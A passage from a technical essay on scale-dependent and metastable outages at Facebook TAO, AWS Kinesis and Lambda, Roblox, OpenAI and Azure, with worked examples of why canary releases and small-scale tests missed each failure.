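1. Someone logs in after a long absence, and their data is no longer in the cache. A TAO server sends 50 or 100 queries to one database at once, each over its own connection.
2. The connections use different cables. If a large file transfer, say, has congested one of them, the queries on that cable finish last, if only by a few milliseconds.
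3. Each connection returns to a pool when its query finishes. The pool reuses the most recently returned connection first, so the connections on the congested cable are now first in line.
4. The pool closes any connection that stays idle for ten seconds. These are mostly connections on the fast cables.
5. Hundreds of TAO servers do the same thing, and together they send enough traffic over the slow cable to keep it congested after the file transfer has finished.

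Suppose a bundle has four cables and a burst of 60 queries puts 15 on each. After the burst, the server needs only 15 connections at a time. It keeps using the 15 that came back last, all on the slow cable, and closes the other 45 after ten seconds. All of its traffic now goes over the slow cable, up from a quarter during the burst.

The pool's designers chose this policy because it keeps open only as many connections as the server needed at its busiest moment in the last ten seconds, which avoids waste if queries arrive independently. But Facebook stores much of a user's data together, so a single login can send a burst of queries to the same database.

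A small canary could not have shown the failure, because no single TAO server can overload a cable. Suppose 400 servers each receive 50 megabits a second over four cables that can each carry 10,000. If the traffic is spread evenly, each cable carries 5,000. If 5% of the servers use the pool described above and the rest have no preference among cables, the canary can raise the load on one cable to 5,750 at most. The policy would have to reach a third of the servers to fill the cable, and if all 400 used it, the load would be twice the cable's capacity. The canary would also keep slightly fewer connections open than the control, which would look like a small improvement.

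Facebook had no recent release to suspect or roll back. The pool had been in TAO since its first version, and the code had not changed significantly in the year before the imbalance first appeared.

### Two years of work on the switches

The failure seemed to have many causes. It sometimes followed a large data transfer, sometimes a hardware fault and sometimes a spike in database queries. It also affected equipment from several manufacturers and more than one data centre. Engineers suspected a metastable state because the imbalance outlasted these events, but they couldn't tell what sustained it.

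For two years, Facebook's engineers treated the imbalance as a problem with the switches. They worked with the manufacturers to find ways to detect it and quickly change the hash to spread connections differently. This kept the problem manageable until Facebook's systems grew, when clearing one cable often moved the congestion to another. The pool still tended to pick slow connections after the hash changed, so TAO could overload a cable again even before the old queue had drained.

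The best clue was that the overloaded cables always carried traffic between TAO and MySQL. TAO chose which connections to reuse but had no information about which cable each one used, and the switches that had this information could not influence the choice. Engineers from the network, TAO and database teams formed a group and asked how the parts could pass information to each other if they were malicious and working together. They realised that delay could carry the information, because the queries were so fast that even two milliseconds of congestion stood out. The connection pool did not need to measure the delay, since it was reflected in the order in which connections came back.

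Facebook fixed the imbalance by reusing the connection that had been idle longest and closing connections that reached a maximum age. The server then rotated through all its connections, so a slow cable got no more than its share of the queries. This needed slightly more open connections, which the databases handled easily.

The engineers kept both policies in the software so they could switch between them while it ran. Several times they congested a cable under the old policy, switched to the new one, and saw the imbalance disappear within seconds. They could not cause the imbalance under the new policy. This is better evidence of the cause than most outage reports offer, because they changed only the pool's policy.

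A test by any one team would probably have left out part of the loop. Network engineers could have sent artificial traffic through the switches, but that traffic would not have shifted towards a slow cable as TAO's did. TAO engineers could have tested the pool on one server without ever filling a cable, and a test of the databases alone would have shown them answering quickly. With the look-aside cache, too, the application's time limit, the database and the cache can each pass a separate test. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find two feedback loops in that system, one between the cache and the web server and one between the web server and the database.

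The cache failure, like a retry storm, can happen in a small system, as it did in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Engineers would have to reduce the cables' capacity or deliberately congest one to reproduce link imbalance with a few servers, and they would have had little reason to do either before they understood the feedback loop.

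## Amazon Kinesis: outages in 2020 and 2024

On 25 November 2020, Amazon Kinesis failed because engineers had added servers to it. Kinesis is an AWS service that processes streams of data, such as logs and measurements, as they arrive. Its failure disrupted other AWS services that depend on it. Bloomberg News' *Amazon Web Services outage hits cloud customers* (2020) reported that roughly two dozen services were affected and that the companies hit included Roku, Adobe and Flickr. The details below come from AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020), and all times are Pacific.

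### One thread for every other server

Kinesis divides its streams into shards, which clusters of back-end servers process. A separate fleet of many thousands of front-end servers authenticates requests, limits excessive traffic and routes each request to the right back-end cluster. To find that cluster, each front-end server keeps a map of the shards in memory, which it builds partly from messages sent by the other front-end servers. Each front-end server ran one thread for every other server in the fleet, and the operating system limited how many threads each server could run.

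In a fleet of *N* servers, each server therefore needed *N* − 1 threads for the others. AWS did not publish the size of the fleet or the limit, so the numbers below are illustrative. Suppose there are 5,000 servers and each can run at most 5,050 of these threads. Each server uses 4,999 and works normally. After engineers add 100 servers, every server needs 5,099, so an increase of 2% puts all of them over the limit.

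The engineers began adding servers at 2:44 a.m. and finished at 3:47. The first alarms came at 5:15, almost an hour and a half later. Part of the delay arose because existing servers took up to an hour to learn of new ones, so some may still have been starting threads at 4:47. AWS does not account for the remaining half hour. Once the servers exceeded the limit, they could not finish building the maps they needed to pass requests on. An operator who added the servers in batches and watched each for 20 minutes might have seen nothing wrong until all of them were in place.

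### Why a comparison or a smaller copy would have passed

The new and old servers needed the same number of threads and crossed the limit together, so comparing them as canary and control would have shown little difference. AWS saw errors in calls from both groups, which made it harder to separate the cause from its effects. The new servers might have failed slightly earlier if they found the rest of the fleet faster than the fleet found them, but AWS does not report this.

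Adding the servers one at a time, with a pause of more than an hour after each, would have kept the fleet from going far over the limit, but the failure would still have affected the whole fleet. In the example, a fleet of 5,051 servers works, and adding one more breaks them all.

AWS mentions no canary for this change, so the outage isn't evidence that a canary missed the fault. The engineers were adding capacity, which normally makes a service safer, and few operators would consider this a risky release.

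A canary of the software would have correctly shown whether it worked at the fleet's size that day. If a new version used one thread per neighbour, a single server running it in a fleet of 5,100 would need 5,099 threads and would fail at once. In a fleet of 3,000, the server would need only 2,999 threads and would pass, as would the full release. The failure would then occur when the fleet grew, even though the software had not changed.

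A proportionally smaller copy of a system can reproduce a retry storm, because only the ratio of load to capacity matters there, but it would not reach the Kinesis thread limit. A slice with a fraction *p* of the Kinesis fleet needs only *pN* − 1 threads per server, while the operating system's limit stays the same. A one-twentieth copy of the enlarged fleet in the example has 255 servers with 254 threads each, about 5% of the limit. Even with as many requests per server as in production, the copy would pass a load test.

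To reproduce the failure in the small copy, engineers would have to lower the thread limit to match, which they would think to do only if they already suspected that limit. It is easier to count threads in small tests, since errors and response times alone would not reveal the problem. Tests with 100 and 200 servers would show 99 and 199 threads per server, and a line through those points crosses the limit at 5,051 servers.

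*Understanding and Detecting Scalability Faults in Large-Scale Distributed Systems* cites this Kinesis outage as an example of a fault discovered in production. Of the 444 faults it covers, 98 depended on the size of the cluster, and the others depended on load, the amount of data or how many components failed at once. In 21 of the 444, the software exhausted a resource that the operating system limits, such as threads or network connections. According to the study, these faults are uncommon in newer versions because developers know the danger and usually fix it early. A simpler limit affected Storm, a program for processing streams, which identified each worker by a 16-bit number, so a deployment could not run more than about 32,000 workers at once.

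Leesatapornwongsa, Stuardo and colleagues (2017) warn in the subtitle of *Scalability Bugs* that even a test with 100 machines can be too small, and the Kinesis front end had many times that number.

### A false lead and a slow restart

The engineers suspected the new servers from the start, but some of the errors seemed unrelated and likely to continue even if the servers were removed. As a precaution, the engineers began removing them while looking for other causes.

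By 7:51 a.m. the engineers had a short list of possible causes, led by a shortage of memory on the servers. Every likely remedy required a new configuration and a restart of the whole front-end fleet, and a wrong guess would have meant doing this twice. They held off until 9:39, when they confirmed that the cause was the thread limit. They did not want to raise the limit without testing, but the old limit would be sufficient again because they had just finished removing the extra servers.

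The first restarted servers began taking traffic at 10:07 a.m. AWS could bring back only a few hundred an hour, because a starting server uses the same resources to build its map and to answer requests. If too many had started too quickly, they would have had little capacity left for requests, and the slow ones might have looked unhealthy and been removed from the fleet again. To speed up the restart, the engineers had the servers fetch their data directly from its authoritative store instead of from neighbouring servers. Errors declined steadily from noon, and Kinesis was back to normal at 10:23 p.m., 17 hours after the first alarms, with the restart taking more than 12 of those hours.

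The length of the outage caused further failures in other AWS services. Cognito, which handles sign-ins for other companies' applications, stored data locally when it could not send it to Kinesis, but this was meant for short interruptions. As the data piled up, a hidden bug made Cognito's web servers stall. Its engineers added capacity, which helped at first, but errors rose sharply by 7:01 a.m. At Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, undelivered measurements filled the memory of the underlying machines from 6:15 a.m., an hour after the first alarms. Both failures required a long Kinesis outage, so a test that cut off Kinesis for five minutes would probably have passed.

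Lambda and Cognito recovered long before Kinesis did. Lambda's errors ended after engineers relieved the memory shortage at 10:36 a.m., and Cognito was normal by 2:18 p.m., after a change that made it less dependent on Kinesis. AWS had trouble telling customers about the problems because its usual tool for updating the public status page relied on Cognito.

### Was the 2020 outage metastable?

The need for a restart suggests that the 2020 outage was metastable, but the evidence is thin. AWS had only just removed the extra servers at 9:39 and began returning restarted ones to service at 10:07, so there was little time to see whether the old fleet would recover by itself. The engineers had also decided on a restart two hours earlier, before they knew the cause. AWS does not describe a sustaining effect either. A server with a broken map failed its requests, but nothing in the summary suggests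 that those failures created more threads. The survey by Huang and colleagues does not list this outage.

The thought experiment in *Modeling Metastability* allows another reading of the outage. If a server that failed to build its map never tried again, it would keep failing after the thread count fell, while a fresh server with the same requests would work. The trigger would then have left a lasting difference even without work amplification, because the server kept its broken map. AWS doesn't say whether the servers would have rebuilt their maps once they had enough threads.

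The restart risked a more familiar kind of feedback loop. If slow servers had dropped out, the remaining ones would have had more requests to answer while still building their maps, and more of them could have become slow. AWS prevented this second failure by restarting gradually, which was the main reason the outage lasted so long. The outage was certainly scale-dependent and possibly metastable.

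### Dividing the fleet into cells

AWS's first remedy was to use larger servers, and therefore fewer of them. It also planned to test a higher thread limit and set alarms on the number of threads. The longer-term remedy was to divide the front end into cells, independent copies of the service that each have a fixed maximum size and serve a share of the customers. The back end already used cells, and AWS had started but not finished dividing the front end.

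With the invented numbers from before, the difference between the remedies appears when traffic doubles. The limit is still 5,050 threads.

| Arrangement | Threads per server now | Threads per server if traffic doubles |
|---|---|---|
| One fleet of 5,100 servers | 5,099 | 10,199 |
| One fleet of 2,550 servers, each twice as powerful | 2,549 | 5,099 |
| Ten cells of 510 servers, growing to twenty cells | 509 | 509 |

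Using larger servers postpones the problem until the fleet grows back to its old size. Dividing the fleet into cells removes the problem, as long as front-end servers exchange messages only within their own cell. Cells also make a full-size test practical, because a full-size cell has only 510 servers. AWS's *Why use a cell-based architecture?* recommends testing a cell past its breaking point to learn how much load it can safely handle, and then adding cells instead of enlarging them.

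Cells improve canary releases for the same reason. If engineers release a change to one cell first, that canary has as many servers as any other cell, so a fault that needs 510 servers can appear in it. AWS expected cells to protect Kinesis even against undiscovered scaling limits, and the 2024 outage tested that expectation.

### July 2024: many small shards

By 2024, Kinesis ran in cells, some for customers and others only for AWS's own services. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024) describes a gradual move to a new design over the previous two years or so. In this design, a cell management system checked the health of each cell's servers, called hosts, and distributed shards among them. AWS had tested the new design extensively, including under load, and had run it in many cells in several regions for many months. Recent upgrades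 of other internal cells in Northern Virginia had also gone well.

One internal cell had an unusual workload, with a very large number of shards that each carried very little data. At 9:09 a.m. on 30 July, AWS began a routine deployment in one part of this cell. The new software was harmless, but AWS had to take hosts out of service one by one to install it, and the cell management system had to move their shards elsewhere.

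The system balanced the hosts mainly by how much data they handled, so it gave a few hosts an enormous number of small shards. Every host regularly sent the management system a status message with information about each of its shards. In a hypothetical case, a host with 100 shards that each carry a megabyte a second would handle as much data as a host with 100,000 shards that each carry a kilobyte a second. If each shard added 100 bytes to the status message, the first host would send 10 kilobytes and the second would send 10 megabytes.

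The hosts could still do their main work, but their status messages were too large to arrive on time and delayed messages from other hosts. The management system treated healthy hosts whose messages were missing as failed, and it moved their shards too. These moves eventually overloaded the component that sets up the secure connections Kinesis needs to process data. By 2:45 p.m., more than five and a half hours after the deployment began, requests to the cell were slow or failing.

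AWS does not explain what completed the feedback loop, but the redistribution of shards is an obvious candidate. Each time the system wrongly treated a host as failed, the remaining hosts received more shards, so their status messages grew longer and more likely to be late. The same mistake occurred in the gaming platform described earlier, where a manager put overloaded servers to sleep for missing heartbeats. Farahbakhsh and colleagues mention a similar incident that began with a broken air conditioner. A program put an overheated server to sleep, a load balancer classified the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, and the server stayed hot.

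The general advice is to make harmful actions provisional and to let helpful ones take effect first. Under this approach, the Kinesis management system would wait before moving shards away from a host whose messages had stopped arriving, and would cancel the move if a late message arrived. The drawback is that shards on a host that really had failed would also have to wait to be moved.

At 4:25 p.m. engineers reduced the data coming from less urgent internal workloads, and by 5:39 errors had started to fall. They then added capacity for setting up secure connections, in two steps. Most requests were succeeding at 6:04, and the cell was back to normal at 9:37. Some backlogs took longer to clear. The system that notifies customers of changes to their stored files finished sending delayed notifications at 2:38 a.m. on 1 August.

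These fixes are typical of a metastable failure, and the 2024 outage is more plausibly metastable than the 2020 one. This isn't certain, because AWS doesn't say when the deployment ended, and the small shards that made the cell vulnerable were there throughout. Rolling back the software would probably have either not helped or made the outage worse, since the engineers would have had to take hosts out of service again.

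### What cells did and did not prevent

The other Kinesis cells kept working throughout the 2024 outage, whereas in 2020 the whole front end had failed. This is good evidence that cells limit the spread of failures. But services including Lambda, the container service ECS and the log service CloudWatch Logs depended on the affected cell, directly or indirectly. Some customers had set up their ECS programs to wait whenever they couldn't write a log entry, and those programs stopped responding to health checks. A failure in one of ten cells affects a tenth of the work only if nothing else depends on that cell.

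Cells did not prevent the failure, because it depended on the number of shards per host. AWS does not say how it limited the size of its Kinesis cells, but a limit on data alone would not have helped, since nearly idle shards use almost none of it. The new system had run successfully for months in other cells, but this was evidence only about workloads like theirs. A canary cell can have the right number of servers but the wrong mix of work. In this case, a realistic test might have needed few resources, because it required many nearly idle shards but little traffic.

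A cell can also outgrow its tested size. On 13 June 2023, AWS was adding servers to the front end of a Lambda cell for an ordinary daily rise in traffic (AWS, 2023). At 11:49 a.m. the cell passed a size that no single cell had reached before, which exposed a hidden defect. Lambda kept reserving places to run customers' code but did not fully use them, and calls failed. Other cells were unaffected. Engineers found the defect within 40 minutes and, since traffic had eased, reduced the front end to its earlier size. New calls began to succeed by 1:30 p.m. and were back to normal by 1:45, although delayed work was not finished until 3:37.

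Judging by the summary, the Lambda outage was scale-dependent but not metastable, because service returned once the cell shrank. Dividing a service into cells is not enough to prevent such failures if the cells can keep growing. AWS had not yet limited every Lambda cell to a well-tested size but said it would do so later that year.

Some parts of a service remain outside the cells, including the router that sends each request to the right cell. AWS's *REL10-BP03 Use bulkhead architectures* says the router has to be shared and advises engineers to keep it as simple as possible. If the router kept a thread for every cell, it could hit the same kind of limit as the Kinesis front end, and no test of a single cell would reveal this. AWS acknowledges that testing cells separately does not test the whole system, but argues that most of the complexity and risk should lie inside the cells.

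Smaller cells are easier to test and expose fewer customers to each failure, but a service then needs more of them. According to AWS's *Cell deployment*, a team that used to run one copy of its service may have to deploy and operate tens, hundreds or thousands.

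## Delayed failures after rollout: Roblox in 2021 and OpenAI in 2024

A staged rollout protects a service only if a bad change causes visible harm before the next step begins. At Roblox, an online game platform, the harm appeared a day after the last rollout step, and the outage lasted 73 hours. At OpenAI, it appeared within about 20 minutes, but by then the change had reached most of the company's clusters.

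### Roblox enables streaming on one more service

In October 2021 Roblox had more than 18,000 servers, and all its backend services depended on a single cluster running HashiCorp's Consul, which they used to find each other. Five servers in the cluster kept the list of what was running where, and five more held read-only copies. One of the first five, the leader, handled every change to the list and copied it to the others.

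In the months before the outage, Roblox engineers had upgraded Consul to get a feature called streaming, according to the company's report, *Roblox Return to Service*. Under the older method, long polling, a client sends a request and Consul holds it open until something changes. With streaming, Consul sends changes over a connection that stays open, which should take less processor time and network capacity. The engineers enabled it for some services, found that it worked as expected, and gradually extended it to more.

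At 14:00 on 27 October, Roblox's engineers enabled streaming on the service that routes traffic. In the same rollout, they increased the number of routing machines by 50% to prepare for the end-of-year rush. Consul ran well for almost a day. At 13:37 on 28 October, engineers noticed that one Consul server was unusually busy and that Vault, the program that stores passwords and keys, had slowed down. The median time to write to Consul rose from under 300 milliseconds to two seconds. By 16:35 the number of players had fallen to half its usual level, and soon the whole platform was down.

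The outage cost Roblox $25 million in revenue and another $6.8 million in credits to game developers, according to Data Center Frontier's *Metaverse Platform Roblox Adds Data Center to Address 73-Hour Outage*. On the day service returned, the chief executive, David Baszucki, blamed growth in the number of servers and ruled out a peak in outside traffic as the cause. In Silicon Republic's *Roblox is back online after a three-day outage*, he also mentions a "subtle bug" that appeared under heavy load. The company's later report describes two faults inside Consul.

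### Many readers and many writers

HashiCorp told Roblox that streaming was more efficient overall but used fewer channels, the queues through which parts of a program communicate. When Consul had very high read and write loads at the same time, reads and writes competed for a single channel, and this contention delayed writes.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how this could stay hidden for months, though a real channel would behave less neatly. Suppose each update occupies the channel for one microsecond per open stream.

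| Situation | Streams | Updates per second | Share of time the channel is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First services with streaming | 400 | 200 | 8% |
| After several months | 4,000 | 200 | 80% |
| Routing service added, quiet day | 6,000 | 150 | 90% |
| Routing service added, busier day | 6,000 | 200 | 120% |
| Benchmark with many streams but few updates | 6,000 | 20 | 12% |

The simplest queueing model predicts an average wait of 54 milliseconds per update on the quiet day, well within the 300 milliseconds that Roblox considered normal. On the busier day, updates arrive faster than the channel can pass them on, so the wait keeps growing. This can happen without a new release between the two days. Roblox doesn't say what changed on 28 October, so a lower rate of updates is only one possible explanation for the good day.

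The benchmark in the last row resembles an earlier test by HashiCorp, which had run streaming at a scale similar to Roblox's without seeing the problem. The problem occurred only with both a large number of streams and a high rate of change. HashiCorp's *Recommendations for operating Consul at scale* now describes the work of service discovery (telling programs where to find each other) as the product of the amount of data, the rate of updates and the number of clients watching for them. If all three double as a company grows, the work rises eightfold.

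The comparison of streaming with long polling was probably correct for the early canaries, since streaming did use fewer resources on those services. But the engineers could not have predicted the contention from processor use, which streaming was meant to reduce. They would have had to measure how long updates waited for the channel and work out how that wait would change with more streams and more updates.

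### Two days of wrong diagnoses

The engineers could have turned streaming off from the start with a configuration change. But the feature had been in use for months, the latest rollout step had appeared to work well for a day, and they investigated other causes first.

Roblox's engineers first suspected a slow machine and replaced it. Then, thinking Consul had too much traffic, they moved it to new machines with 128 processor cores each, twice as many as before. Neither change helped. They shut Consul down, restored its data from a few hours earlier and blocked network access so that it could start with little traffic. It looked healthy until they removed the block, and by 04:00 on 29 October writes were taking two seconds again.

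The engineers next suspected that thousands of programs reconnecting at once kept making Consul fail again. They cut services from hundreds of running copies to fewer than ten and had them report their health every ten minutes instead of every minute. Consul ran well at first, but by 02:00 on 30 October it was failing again under a much smaller load. This made an ordinary retry storm or a simple shortage of capacity less likely, and the engineers began examining Consul's own code and logs.

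The engineers found that writes were blocked for long periods, and guessed that the 128-core machines had made this worse. This was plausible because the processors spent most of their time waiting for access to shared data, and these machines had two processor chips, which makes sharing slower. But going back to 64 cores didn't help. The engineers then traced the waiting to the streaming code and turned the feature off everywhere. The change had spread by 15:51 on 30 October, about 50 hours after the first symptoms, and the median write time fell to 300 milliseconds.

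The failure was harder to diagnose because Roblox's monitoring systems depended on Consul, so they gave engineers less information during the outage.

### A log that stayed large

Some Consul servers were slow whenever they became leader, even with streaming off. The engineers kept those servers from remaining leader and continued the recovery. HashiCorp found the cause only in the following days.

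Consul kept a log of recent changes in a file managed by BoltDB. When Consul deleted old entries, the file did not shrink. BoltDB kept a list of the freed four-kilobyte pages so that it could reuse them. On the server that the engineers examined, the file took up 4.2 gigabytes but held only 489 megabytes of data. The list of free pages had nearly a million entries and took up 7.8 megabytes, and BoltDB wrote the whole list to disk with every addition to the log. A change of 16 kilobytes or less therefore caused a write almost 500 times as large. At 100 such changes a second, BoltDB would have had to write about 780 megabytes a second instead of 1.6.

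HashiCorp's *WAL LogStore backend overview* warns that a long list of free pages can form suddenly after a burst of writes. A short test on a newly installed server would probably miss it, because the file would not have had time to grow and empty. HashiCorp suggests comparing the disk write rate with the rate of data arriving over the network. If the disk rate is at least five times higher, the list is the likely reason.

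Roblox attributes the enlarged writes to a pattern of use that arose during the incident. If so, the outage left behind a condition that kept slowing the servers after streaming was off, and reducing traffic would not have removed it. HashiCorp and Roblox eventually copied the data into a compact file. This part of the outage fits the thought experiment in *Modeling Metastability*, since a server that had been through the incident would respond more slowly than a fresh one to the same requests. The streaming fault was scale-dependent, but no feedback loop is needed to explain why it persisted, because streaming stayed on until the engineers disabled it. The two faults are hard to separate completely because both slowed writes to around two seconds, and Roblox's report does not measure how much each contributed at each stage.

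The outage continued after Consul was fixed because the caches were still unhealthy. Restoring them took until 05:00 on 31 October because the tool for deploying them was built for small adjustments to a running system. To avoid the overload that a mass return can cause, Roblox admitted players in steps of roughly 10% from 10:00, checking the databases and caches each time. All players had access by 16:45.

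Afterwards, Roblox moved some important services to their own Consul clusters and deleted a large amount of obsolete data. It also began dividing its servers into cells. By December 2023, cells of about 1,400 machines each were serving more than 70% of its backend traffic (Roblox, 2023), and the following July it had 34 cells (Roblox, 2024). As at Kinesis, cells should also make canaries more informative, provided that each cell has its own Consul. Roblox's engineers warn that if a harmful request has broken one cell, sending it to a healthy cell may break that one too.

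### OpenAI and the square of the cluster

OpenAI's outage on 11 December 2024 began with a new telemetry service intended to make its systems more reliable. The company ran ChatGPT and its other services on hundreds of clusters managed by Kubernetes, which assigns programs to machines. Each cluster has a control plane, which configures and coordinates the machines, and a data plane, which runs the services for users. Programs and engineers reach the control plane through its API servers. The telemetry service would collect detailed measurements of the control plane.

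According to OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024), the configuration unintentionally made every node perform resource-intensive operations on the API servers, and the work per operation grew with the size of the cluster. The total work therefore grew roughly with the square of the number of nodes. OpenAI had tested the service on a staging cluster the day before and seen no problem.

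OpenAI doesn't name the operations, but Mauskop (2024), in *Breaking down OpenAI's outage*, describes a likely kind from his work at Render, a cloud hosting company. A telemetry service usually runs one copy on each node, and when a copy starts it may request a list of the programs running on its own node. The database behind Kubernetes doesn't index programs by node, so the control plane may have to list every program in the cluster and discard nearly all of them, though the request looks small to a developer because the response is small.

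Suppose that the staging cluster has 100 nodes, the largest production cluster has 5,000, and each node makes one request a minute. Each request takes one unit of work for every node in the cluster. Suppose too that each control plane's capacity is proportional to its cluster's size, with 100,000 units a minute in staging and 5 million in production.

| Test | Nodes with the service | Work per node | Total work per minute | Share of control-plane capacity |
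|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole staging cluster | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10% |
| 1% of the large cluster | 50 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 5% |
| Whole large cluster | 5,000 | 5,000 | 25,000,000 | 500% |

With the service on every node in staging, the control plane is only 10% busy with it. The production control plane is 50 times larger, but its load is 2,500 times greater, because the cluster has 50 times as many nodes and each node causes 50 times as much work.

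The 50 nodes in the large cluster would have provided the missing measurement of how much work one node's requests cause at full cluster size. They use only 5% of the control plane's capacity, half the share used in staging, and cause no failures. However, they are only 1% of the nodes, so the full release would need about 500% of capacity. Even two nodes in the large cluster would have caused as much work as all 100 in staging. On a busy control plane, that work might be hard to distinguish from normal variation, so the operator would need to count the new service's work separately.

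Comparing the 50 nodes with the other 4,950 would have missed the problem, because all 5,000 share the same API servers and the new service might use little memory or processor time on the nodes. OpenAI checked memory and processor use in all clusters before deployment, since its main worry was that the service would take resources from programs already running, but it did not check the load on the API servers.

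The canary could not have reproduced OpenAI's overload, but an engineer could have calculated it from the canary's measurements, because each node added the same amount of extra work. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* argues that even a canary with production traffic cannot prevent problems that occur only under full load, which is too pessimistic for this failure. Roblox's contention would have been much harder to predict from a canary, because it depended on two quantities that varied separately.

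OpenAI had encountered a similar problem before. Its article *Scaling Kubernetes to 2,500 nodes* (2018) describes a research cluster that ran into trouble after passing about 1,000 nodes. Two monitoring programs were querying the API servers from every node, and engineers fixed the problem by making them query less often. *Scaling Kubernetes to 7,500 nodes* (2021), also from OpenAI, advises caution with any API request whose load grows with the cluster. It recommends against letting programs on every node contact the API servers and suggests placing a shared cache between them. Both articles concern research clusters, and OpenAI does not say whether the people who deployed the telemetry service knew of this advice. An automatic check of API load would in any case have been more reliable than a written rule.

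### Twenty minutes of cached addresses

An overloaded control plane need not affect users immediately, because programs that are already running can continue without it. At OpenAI, however, programs found each other through DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, and DNS depended on the control plane's API servers. Each node cached recent DNS answers, so programs could still reach each other and the service looked healthy until those answers expired.

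The cached answers expired over about 20 minutes. The deployment took only 29 minutes to reach all clusters, so it was nearly complete when users began to notice problems.

| Time on 11 December | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:23 p.m. | Engineers merge the change and start the deployment process |
| 2:51 p.m. | The change begins to reach clusters |
| 3:13 p.m. | Alerts notify engineers |
| 3:16 p.m. | Users see the first minor effects, and engineers identify the cause |
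| 3:20 p.m. | The change has reached all clusters |
| 3:27 p.m. | Engineers begin moving traffic away from affected clusters |
| 3:40 p.m. | The effect on users is greatest |
| 4:36 p.m. | The first cluster recovers |
| 5:36–5:45 p.m. | The API for developers, then ChatGPT, has largely recovered |
| 7:38 p.m. | All clusters have recovered |

OpenAI elsewhere gives 3:12 p.m. as the time of deployment and doesn't explain how this fits the longer interval. If the change spread at a steady pace from 2:51, it had reached about three-quarters of the clusters by the first alert and 86% when users were first affected. The outage was worst 20 minutes after the last clusters received the change, which is consistent with the lifetime of the cached answers.

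If a change spreads evenly over a time *T* and its harm appears after a delay *D*, a share *D*/*T* of the fleet has the change before anyone sees the harm. With a delay of 20 minutes, keeping that share to 5% would take a rollout of 400 minutes, or nearly seven hours. Pausing between steps is faster. An operator could release to one large cluster, then to twice as many new clusters at each later step, waiting 30 minutes after each. Eight steps would cover 255 clusters in four hours, and the cached answers would expire during the first pause.

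Waiting is less dependable for a fault like Roblox's. A cached address expires on a schedule, but contention appears when enough reads and writes happen to coincide, which may take a day or a month. *Quick takes on the recent OpenAI public incident write-up* points out that slow rollouts also make the first signs of trouble smaller. If nobody notices until the rollout is over, it is harder to connect the failure with a change that spread over many hours or days.

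Measuring the load on the control plane directly would have avoided most of the delay at OpenAI, because the load would have risen as soon as the nodes began their requests, while the cached addresses still worked.

### A rollback that needed the broken control plane

OpenAI's engineers knew the cause by 3:16 p.m., within minutes of the first alert, whereas Roblox's engineers had needed two days to find theirs. The fix was to remove the telemetry service, but that required sending instructions through the API servers, which were too overloaded to accept them.

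OpenAI's engineers simultaneously reduced the number of nodes, blocked network access to the API servers to stop new expensive requests, and gave the API servers more resources. In the invented example, halving the 5,000-node cluster would cut the work to a quarter, but the control plane would still be overloaded. The engineers would have to shrink the cluster to about 2,200 nodes for the work to fit within the same capacity. Blocking requests could work faster, provided that the engineers kept their own access to the API servers.

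These measures eventually let the engineers into some control planes, where they removed the service and saw immediate recovery. Other clusters stayed degraded because many programs tried to download what they needed at the same time. Engineers had to intervene again in those clusters.

The outage was scale-dependent but mostly not metastable. The telemetry service kept sending requests until engineers removed it, so the original cause persisted throughout the outage. Programs also made many more DNS queries once their cached addresses expired, which amplified the load on the control plane. Engineers could not roll back the change for more than an hour, but the system recovered quickly once they did, which suggests that the extra DNS load was not enough to sustain the failure.

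On 29 October 2025, Azure Front Door, Microsoft's network for delivering websites, had both a delayed failure and a faulty rollback configuration. Microsoft explains that changes to customer settings produced incompatible data. The data did not cause a failure immediately, so it passed every health check in a staged rollout and spread worldwide. It also entered the snapshot that Microsoft kept as the "last known good" configuration. InfoQ (2025) reported that the disruption lasted nearly nine hours and also affected Microsoft 365 and Xbox Live. A saved configuration is safe to roll back to only if engineers wait long enough for faults to appear before declaring it good.

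### Which of OpenAI's remedies would have caught it

OpenAI promised five improvements, of which the most relevant was a more careful staged rollout for all infrastructure changes, with continuous checks on the control plane as well as on the services that users see. This would very probably have stopped the change early if an early step included a large cluster and the checks either stopped the rollout automatically or left engineers time to do so. In December, the change kept spreading for seven minutes after the first alert. Operators often prefer to begin with small clusters because a failure there affects fewer users, but a rollout in order of size would have left the most informative test until last. Starting with a few nodes in the largest cluster limits the risk and still shows how much load each node adds at full cluster size. OpenAI already had a way to do this, since its 2021 article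 describes using labels to choose which nodes run a program.

The second promise was to test faults deliberately, by cutting the data plane off from the control plane and by releasing bad changes. Cutting off the control plane could have exposed the dependence on DNS, though not the resource-intensive requests. The test would have to outlast the DNS caches. After ten minutes, many cached addresses would still be valid, and engineers might wrongly conclude that users could do without the control plane. A deliberately bad release would help only if it overloaded the control plane and left the individual nodes healthy.

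Emergency access to the API servers, the third promise, would have shortened the outage but not prevented it. Kubernetes can already give administrators' requests priority over those of ordinary programs, though OpenAI does not say whether it used this feature. In June 2025 the company lacked a different emergency tool when a routine operating-system update cut many of its GPU servers off from the network. Errors on ChatGPT peaked at about 35%, and OpenAI said that recovery took longer because it had no emergency way to restore the connection. OpenAI may still have kept its earlier promise, since access to an API server would not reconnect a machine to the network.

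OpenAI also said it would speed up cluster startup by improving caching and limiting how quickly programs fetch what they need. Faster startup would have helped the clusters that stayed degraded after the rollback.

The remaining promise, to separate the data plane from the control plane, might have prevented any effect on users. Mauskop offers some evidence from Render, where an overloaded control plane brought down DNS in January 2022 and requests to running services failed. Render then moved its DNS servers to other machines. In May 2024 a telemetry service overloaded several of Render's control planes at once, but running services continued to work. This second incident was very similar to OpenAI's, although two incidents at one company are not a controlled comparison. Mauskop also thinks OpenAI's explanation is slightly wrong. In his experience, DNS servers need the API server only when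 they start, and otherwise answer from memory. He suspects that OpenAI ran its DNS servers on the control-plane machines, where the overload or the attempted repairs could have restarted them. If he is right, a small configuration change would have greatly reduced the damage.

However, separation has a drawback for canary releases. The longer users can do without the control plane, the longer a change can damage it without affecting any measurement of the user-facing service. If OpenAI had extended the life of its cached addresses from 20 minutes to a day without monitoring the control plane, the December change would have reached every cluster before any user saw an error.

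## Overload during recovery: Google Cloud and AWS in 2025

Fixing the cause of an outage doesn't always end it, because thousands of machines may then restart or reconnect at once, which can take more capacity than normal operation. This surge, sometimes called a restart herd, prolonged two of the largest cloud outages of 2025. Testing a rollback on a few servers would have created too little load to reproduce the overload.

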